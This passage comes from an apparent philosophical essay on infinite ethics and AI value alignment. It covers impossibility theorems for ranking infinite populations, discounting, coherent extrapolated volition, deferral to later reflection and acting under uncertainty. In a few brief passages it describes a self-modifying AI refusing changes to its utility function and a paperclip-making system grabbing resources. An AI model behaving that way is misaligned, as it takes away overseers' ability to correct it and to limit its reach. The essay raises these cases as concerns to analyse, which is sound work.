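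A continuous value that satisfies finite Anonymity must therefore count all these worlds as equally good. Of the five rules in the table, only the halving weights give a continuous value, and they violate finite Anonymity. An agent whose value is not continuous may still have a best plan in many situations, but it isn't guaranteed to have one. Designers who want that guarantee have a mathematical reason to adopt the halving weights, the form of value that treats people most unequally.

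In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an interpretation that seems purely technical changes what an agent does. The agent can take a reward of 1 at every step, or try for 2 each time with a 50% chance that the interaction ends before it gets the reward. The first step counts for 1/2, the next for 1/4, and so on. If an ending means death, the safe policy is worth 1 and the risky one 2/3. But an ending could also mean that the agent's theory stops making predictions. If the agent cautiously assumes that it will get the lowest possible reward, which is 1, from that step on, the risky policy is worth 4/3. The agent then takes the risk, even though the rewards and their weights haven't changed.

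### What a written specification can contain

A specification is finite, so it can contain only a ranking that somebody can describe. By the theorems of Zame and Lauwers, nobody can describe a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies both Pareto and finite Anonymity. A designer who wants transitivity must therefore leave some worlds unranked or give up one of those two principles.

These theorems concern all possible worlds, but a designer might settle for fewer. Suppose a specification covers only worlds whose utilities eventually repeat, which includes Alternating but not Thinning. To compare two of them, we subtract the second world's utilities from the first's and keep a running total. The first world is better if the total grows without limit and worse if it falls without limit. Otherwise the total eventually repeats, and the first world is better if the total's average over one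 cycle is positive, worse if it is negative, and equally good if it is zero. A short program could do this, and the ranking is complete and satisfies Pareto and finite Anonymity. But the ranking still depends on the order of the list. It puts 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, …, because the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0, … and averages 0.5.

A designer who wants to cover all worlds could weaken Pareto instead, but how much it must be weakened depends on fine distinctions. Suppose the weaker principle requires ranking one world above another only when nobody is worse off and, from some point in the list onwards, the people who gain always make up at least a fixed share of everyone counted so far. If there are finitely many utility levels, one ranking that works compares worlds by the lowest value that the running average of utility keeps returning to or coming close to. *On the Representation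 and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* also reports an explicit formula that Petri found for this case.

Suppose the gains go to persons 3–6, 25–120, 721–5,040 and so on, with each group containing far more people than come before it. The people who gain make up 83% of the first 120 people, 14% of the first 720 and 88% of the first 5,040. Their share keeps returning to a high level, but the low points in between get closer to zero. If we also require changes like this to count as improvements, no complete ranking that satisfies finite Anonymity can be described explicitly, even when every utility is 0 or 1.

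*On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* studies complete rankings that satisfy finite Anonymity and count every gain to a share of people approaching 100% as an improvement. Such a ranking has an explicit description if and only if there are finitely many utility levels. A computer that stores each utility with a fixed number of digits has only finitely many levels, so a designer could write such a ranking down, but the need to round numbers for storage is a poor reason to adopt a view about value.

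Principles about inequality raise similar problems. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) studies several, including the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it narrows the gap between them. Explicit rankings that satisfy these principles exist when every set of possible utility levels has a lowest member, as with 1, 2, 3 and so on. For some other sets of levels, any such ranking depends on an object that nobody can construct.

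Leaving worlds unranked avoids choosing among these compromises. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) suggests that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions should either leave some outcomes unranked or assign a probability to one outcome being better than another. His reasons come from theorems about finite populations, in which attractive principles rank several outcomes in a circle.

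Using probabilities doesn't remove the conflict between principles. If three principles require A to be better than B, B better than C and C better than A, every transitive ranking violates at least one of them. The probabilities of violating the three principles therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of those probabilities is 1/3 or more.

A system that leaves outcomes unranked also needs a rule for acting when it can't rank its options. Eckersley lists several, such as doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random or treating the options as equally good, and admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing can lead to a clearly bad result in an infinite world, although it looks the most cautious. In the earlier case, where infinitely many rescuers choose alike, saving five people and saving one are incomparable, but both are better than saving nobody. A system that did nothing whenever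 it couldn't rank its best options would save nobody.

### Systems that people actually build

The argument so far has been about designers who write down a ranking of worlds, which AI developers mostly don't do. Wyeth and Hutter note that in the first and largest stage of training, the most advanced systems mainly learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), although reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, still plays an important role. A system trained in these ways may have no settled ranking of infinite worlds. If we asked it about Alternating and Thinning, it would give some answer, but that wouldn't tell us much about how it would act.

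Eckersley considers a related objection that the problem disappears if a system learns its aims from human feedback instead of a written formula. He replies that if the learned ranking is complete, it still has to violate some of the principles. Likewise, a network that scores infinite worlds produces a complete ranking of them, so its scores violate Pareto or Permutation Invariance no matter what it learns. The earlier worlds A and C show that this happens even with simple repeating patterns. But the violation matters only if the network's scores for such worlds influence what a system does.

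An AI system's mistakes about finite matters are much more likely to cause harm than its mistakes about infinite worlds, and to cause it sooner. Eckersley mentions systems that help allocate doctors' time and laboratory tests, which already trade off the length and quality of different people's lives. A mistake in such a system can harm patients now, whatever the right view of infinite worlds, so it makes sense to check for mistakes about finite matters first.

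The two kinds of mistake can also be connected, because the workarounds that Ord objected to, such as discounting, change finite choices too. If a designer makes a system discount the future by 1% a year so that its sums converge, the system will count one life today as much as about 21,000 lives a thousand years from now. If it used that rate to decide how securely to store nuclear waste, it could make a serious mistake even if human history is finite. This is probably the most likely way for infinite ethics to affect an AI system.

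Many systems will never encounter the problem because their aims are limited. A system that tries to reduce waiting times in one hospital over the next month doesn't have to compare infinite worlds. Its objective may still be wrong, for example because it ignores what happens to patients sent elsewhere, but the staff can notice that and correct it. The problem applies mainly to powerful systems whose aims cover everyone, everywhere, for all time.

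Even so, a limited aim doesn't guarantee limited behaviour. Eckersley cites Bostrom's argument that a system told to make exactly one million paperclips might never be certain it had counted correctly, and so might keep acquiring resources to make sure. Eckersley thinks this would probably be easy to prevent, for instance by rounding off the system's estimate of its chance of success or by applying a small penalty to each further action.

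## Can the question be left to later reflection?

The commenter on *Infinite ethics comparisons* thought that hoping to figure out our values in advance "seems to be giving up the game", which most naturally means the game of building systems that help people whatever their values turn out to be. A system that is safe only if its designers already know the right values leaves the hard part unsolved, because nobody knows them. If a system could help people whatever their values, we would not need to rank Alternating and Thinning before building it. Wiser people could rank them later, or discover that there is no ranking to find.

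Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, similarly complained in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that people kept proposing a few great moral principles for machines without asking what would happen if the principles were wrong. The alternative is indirect specification, in which designers give a system a procedure for discovering values or deferring to them, instead of the values themselves.

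### Asking the people it works for

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano defined an aligned system as one that is trying to do what you want it to do. A system can try to do this without knowing what you want. In an example from *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, a system tries to buy apples because it believes its user wants them. If the user doesn't, the system is mistaken but still aligned. A system that makes a moral mistake can likewise still be aligned. An aligned system would also try to understand its user's preferences better.

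If such a system had to choose between Alternating and Thinning, it would ask the user. But the order in which it listed the people could determine her answer, so it would have to show her more than one order. If her answer reversed, the system would have to treat that as evidence that she has no preference.

Correction is also harder here than with apples. The user can see that she got the wrong groceries, but nobody can inspect two infinite populations and notice that the system created the worse one. People would have to step in before the system acted, so the system would have to report that its plan depends on comparing infinite populations. They could then refuse the plan without knowing which population was better.

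### Extrapolating what people would want

Yudkowsky's own proposal goes beyond asking people what they want. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, since he would ask for it if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a system works out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. It then acts where those wishes agree.

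Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong with an extrapolation, and infinite worlds could produce all of them.

| Problem | Meaning | How it could arise here |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The result is unpredictable | Someone ends up favouring Alternating, or neither world, depending on which argument she hears first |
| Muddle | The result contradicts itself | Someone insists on both Pareto and full Anonymity |
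| Distance | The person's present self would find the result hard to understand | Someone ranks the worlds by a theory that uses mathematics nobody has invented yet |

Where humanity's course is unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants the system to leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, a newly built system should leave the problem pending instead of guessing, and either call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

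He also wants the system to act more readily on "no" than on "yes". Suppose our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling our lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Similarly, nearly everybody's extrapolated wishes would presumably include a ban on an infinite hell. A system could enforce that ban without a view about Alternating and Thinning. Later in the essay, though, Yudkowsky decides not to fix these rules at the start, because they might make it too hard for people to replace the procedure with a better one.

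Arbital's later article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes what to do when people's extrapolated wishes disagree. If they all want to avoid being killed but want different pizza toppings, the system should protect them and leave the toppings alone. This works because each person can have a different pizza. It works less well if people disagree about whether to create a population with utilities 2, 6, 2, 6, … or one with 3, 4, 3, 4, …, because only one of the two populations can exist.

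The article's advice about inconsistent people is more useful. Someone might prefer onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Offering her all three at once, or working out what she would ask for if she learned that her preferences were circular, would help her more than refusing to deal with her. Similarly, a person who accepts Pareto, transitivity, Permutation Invariance and completeness has contradictory views about infinite worlds, but a system can still help her with ordinary tasks such as getting lunch.

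### Handing the question on

We could also postpone the whole question. In a 2022 post, *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, the alignment researcher Nate Soares argues that the people who develop very powerful AI should first use it to remove the danger that somebody destroys the world with such technology, then return the question of what to do with the universe to some healthy process that allows for moral growth. They should make no lasting decisions under time pressure. He asks us to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals two thousand years ago, and thinks it would be just as tragic if any modern society did so.

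Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion about infinities in *On infinite ethics*. He thinks taking the subject seriously now means helping our species reach "a wise and empowered future" and letting our successors continue from there. He would be nervous if an argument about infinite value led somebody to quit a job preventing pandemics and try to help humanity break out of a simulation.

Soares and Carlsmith disagree about how much the successors will have to do. Soares thinks that handing over the future well doesn't look especially tricky, and that a short period of reflection is better than a long one if the short one is enough. Carlsmith imagines that understanding infinite ethics will take nearly all the relevant mathematics, along with solutions to cosmology, physics and metaphysics, and probably concepts that people today couldn't grasp. If he is right, a society could resolve most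 of its moral disagreements and still be far from answering this question.

### The deferral procedure has a form too

A procedure that defers to later reflection can still commit a system to a view about infinite worlds in advance. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* suggests defining the utility of a world as how good one would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. This leaves open what one would judge, but the definition assigns every possible world a real number, so it assumes that one would rank all of them, including the infinite ones.

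Suppose that after long reflection a woman concludes that Alternating-plus, the version with person 4 raised, is better than Alternating, and that Thinning is incomparable with both. The definition still requires a number for Thinning. If that number is higher than Alternating's, the system will treat Thinning as better than Alternating. If it isn't, it must be lower than the number for Alternating-plus, and the system will treat Thinning as worse than Alternating-plus. Either way, the system will use a ranking she never made.

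*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects more generally that utility functions don't account for the possibility that our values are incommensurable, meaning no common scale measures them all. Yudkowsky similarly says that human psychology doesn't run on utility functions, so choosing that format alone guarantees some mismatch with how people decide.

Designers could fix this by letting reflection produce a ranking with gaps. They would then need a rule for what the system does when it reaches a gap, but they could at least see that they were adding that rule.

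Anyone who leaves the question to later reflection also has to decide whose reflection counts. Arbital recommends starting with all living humans. It rejects starting with every sapient being that probably exists in an infinite multiverse, each weighted by some measure, because many of these beings might want horribly alien things, they aren't here to protest, and humanity's extrapolated wishes can always include them later if that turns out to be right.

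Another reason to avoid this option is that it would bring back the problem we were trying to postpone. If infinitely many voters favour an outcome and infinitely many oppose it, we can't say what share are in favour without an order or a set of weights, just as we couldn't say what share of cows have two heads. A designer would have to settle part of infinite ethics just to count the votes, which isn't necessary with about eight billion voters.

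But a commenter on the Arbital article doubts that living humans are the obvious group to choose. Someone with many children might give weight to future generations, someone rich might weight people by their influence, and a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived. According to the commenter, none of these choices is obvious enough to settle the argument. Including future generations would also make the number of voters infinite if the generations never ended.

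The designers then need a way to combine what the voters want. Arbital mentions Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which each view has limited influence, which can be concentrated on the decisions most important to that view. A small minority who strongly oppose cruelty to animals could therefore prevent it if the majority don't care much. A view that attaches infinite importance to something also wouldn't automatically override the others, because it too would have only its share of influence.

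However, a note added to the article in 2023 describes a serious flaw in the original version, which picks one participant at random to decide everything if negotiations fail. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everybody else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The other participants then face a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 100, an average loss of 0.01. They would give up nearly everything to avoid the random draw. If the hell could be infinite and they counted it as infinitely bad, a single such person among eight billion would be enough. A rule for combining people's wishes can therefore give some people power over the rest because a problem about infinite value is unsolved.

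### If reflection doesn't converge

A commenter under *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* objected that "There is no neutral procedure." People who reflect from different starting points can reach different stable views, and any standard for choosing between methods of reflection is itself one of our preferences. The commenter didn't think this was a disaster, because we can choose a good method and admit that our values influenced the choice.

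Another participant was more optimistic about agreement, arguing that human brains are very similar, people have already converged a great deal on moral questions, and negotiation can produce good compromises. They expected people to agree more about slavery than about chocolate and vanilla ice cream, but people don't need to agree about ice cream because each person can choose their own. They also thought many remaining conflicts would be easy to avoid, since people mostly care about how their own lives go and the universe has plenty of room.

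Infinite ethics is a hard case for this reply. A view about which infinite population is better concerns the whole arrangement of the world, so we can't leave it to each individual, as we can with taste in ice cream. The commenter on Arbital makes the general point that altruistic preferences of this kind are the important ones, and that they almost inevitably compete because satisfying them takes resources. We also have no record of moral progress on infinite populations, like the one on slavery, that would lead us to expect agreement.

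The impossibility theorems give a more specific reason to expect disagreement. One person might read Askell first, conclude that spacing is morally irrelevant, and give up completeness. Another might read Wilkinson first, conclude that we must be able to choose in the firing line case, and give up Pareto for people. Each could then hear the other's arguments and not change their mind. Because the principles they started with contradict each other, further reflection can only change which one a person is most willing to give up.

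In the discussion of Soares's post, one participant compared morality to the rules of chess, which people can be mistaken or uncertain about even though there is something to be right about. The comparison also suggests that some questions might not have an answer yet. On an endless board, bishops could move as they usually do. But a pawn becomes a queen when it reaches the last row, and an endless board may have no last row. Studying the ordinary rules more carefully won't tell us what to do with the pawn. We would have to make up a rule, and several might be equally good.

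Yudkowsky thinks it quite unlikely that there is one grand theory of morality for us to discover, and expects that we will have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". If he is right, leaving a question to later reflection means letting somebody else decide it, not waiting for them to discover an existing answer. This can still be wise, since they may know more than we do and be under less of the time pressure that worries Soares. And if we would be happy with any of the views they might reach, it matters little that they could have reached a different one.

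### Acting in the meantime

A system has to act while it waits for an answer. Christiano raised this in a discussion of his theorem about unbounded utilities, using the example of someone deciding whether humanity should hurry to settle space. He gave at least a 5% chance that a civilization could survive for an extraordinarily long time on almost no energy, with more than 10¹⁰⁰ times as many happy lives as he might otherwise expect. There might be a 1% chance that resources gathered early bring exponential returns, which would make speed hugely important. He gave perhaps a 20% chance that the universe is so vast that it contains many civilizations like ours beyond our reach, which would make avoiding extinction more important than speed.

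If we base decisions on the possibility with the most people, we get no stable advice, because different ways of matching up the possibilities make different ones dominate, and we can always imagine a larger one. Christiano therefore recommended an interim theory that doesn't give a universe priority just because it is big. Under this theory, we would use our actual probabilities for universes of different sizes and, within each universe, still prefer more flourishing people to fewer.

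He didn't spell out the details, but one simple version measures success in each universe as a share of what is possible there. Suppose we are 90% sure that the universe has room for a trillion lives and 10% sure that it has room for 10¹⁰⁰. One project would secure an extra tenth of what is possible in the smaller universe and nothing in the larger one. Another would secure an extra fifth of what is possible in the larger universe and nothing in the smaller one. The second project is better by a factor of more than 10⁸⁷ if we count expected lives, but the first is better if we count expected shares, by 0.09 to 0.02.

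This is a form of bounded utility, used as a stopgap. It limits how much a huge universe can distort our choices, but it doesn't determine which of two infinite populations counts as the greater success. A designer would have to add a rule for that, such as having the system use the sum of differences whenever the total gain or the total loss is finite, and refer the plan to people whenever both are infinite.

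Christiano's opponent in the discussion preferred a different stopgap, which was to separate the model they act on from their uncertainty about whether that model is right. They argued that "infinite utility" means nothing in their present model, and that a small chance of making sense of it one day doesn't require them to include infinities in their calculations now. They also thought that parts of the universe we can't reach shouldn't affect what we do, and that computing errors would keep even a very efficient civilization from growing without limit.

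This is easier to follow than Christiano's rule and closer to how most people live. Carlsmith objects that ignoring infinities makes us "passive" about them, meaning that something other than our choices determines what happens. He expects future people to take infinite benefits and harms very seriously, and can imagine them being horrified at how casual we were. But he admits that our attempts to steer infinite outcomes will be poor for some time. That seems a good reason for an AI system to keep infinities out of its everyday decisions, provided that it tells people when a plan would deliberately affect an infinite population.

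Designers must be able to remove whichever stopgap they choose. Yudkowsky recalls realizing that a self-modifying system that maximizes a fixed utility function won't let anyone change that function, because the change would make it less successful by its current standard. A designer who installed Christiano's interim theory as the system's final aim could therefore make it permanent. For the theory to remain replaceable, the system would have to treat it as its best instructions so far and accept new ones.

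### Choices that can't be undone

Keeping options open is worth more when a mistake would be permanent. Suppose we could create a new universe with an endless population, and on later reflection we would judge this to be either very good or equally bad. We give a good universe a value of 1 and a bad one −1. If we wait until we know, we have a 90% chance of still being able to create it.

If good and bad are equally likely, creating the universe now has an expected value of 0. Waiting has an expected value of 0.45, because we would go ahead only if the verdict was good. Acting now is better only if we are more than about 91% sure that the universe would be good. But if waiting leaves just a 10% chance of being able to create it, acting now is better once we are more than about 53% sure.

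The example also assumes that later reflection will get the answer right, and that we can assign equal and opposite finite values to a good and a bad infinite universe. We may be unable to justify either assumption. Still, even without assigning numbers, we can see that creating the universe permanently removes the option of not creating it, while waiting may preserve both options.

Soares expects that a small group will have to take drastic action with powerful AI to prevent a catastrophe. He admits that this creates an enormous moral hazard, since the group could use the same power to impose its own values, but argues that doing nothing is worse because "then the world ends ignominiously". His plan therefore still involves some irreversible choices, but only those needed to give people time to make the others.

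However, we can't postpone everything. Carlsmith thinks our decisions may well be correlated with those of infinitely many similar people, and he considers this the most plausible way for us to influence an infinite population. If they are correlated, we already have that influence whenever we decide anything, and waiting gives us evidence that those people are waiting too. Carlsmith doubts that we could then just do what is best locally, because our choices might also be correlated with those of beings very unlike us.

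### The case for doing some philosophy first

All these proposals assume that designers should aim at what people would want. Dale and Saad question this assumption in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. They call it "far from obvious that human preferences are what we should align AIs with", and point out that humanity includes sociopaths and sadists. If Dale and Saad are right, designers can't leave all of moral philosophy until later, because they need some of it to choose whom or what to defer to.

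Arbital describes a safeguard against the possibility that most people would, even on reflection, choose something monstrous. The system extrapolates everybody's wishes, then checks whether the project's contributors would approve of the result, judging by their own extrapolated wishes. If they wouldn't, it starts again, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated wishes that would have them ignore others if they had the power. If the contributors would reject that result too, the system shuts down. But the safeguard works only for outcomes that the contributors would recognise as monstrous, and they might approve a terrible way of treating infinite populations because it followed from their own theory.

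Some people believe in moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants. Yudkowsky replies that extrapolation will lead people to accept any argument that every open-minded person who heard it would have to accept. That covers moral truths human beings could reach by argument, but a procedure that starts from human minds may have no way to find truths we would never come to believe, however long we thought about them.

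A system that reflects on our behalf also has to judge which arguments are good, and careful philosophers disagree about that in infinite ethics. Teaching the system to trust simple general principles would favour Askell's view, while teaching it to trust reactions to particular cases, such as the firing line, would favour Wilkinson's, even if the designer had never heard of Alternating or Thinning.

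Arbital calls CEV far too difficult for a first attempt and recommends starting with a system that carries out a limited task. Designers would still have to give that system a safe objective, but they could do so without deciding whose reflection should govern the universe, or what anyone would conclude about infinitely many people. A more demanding alternative is for nobody to build a very powerful system until philosophers have settled such questions, or until someone has a plan that works under every serious answer to them. For infinite ethics alone, this could mean waiting for all the mathematics and physics on Carlsmith's list, and developers are unlikely to wait.
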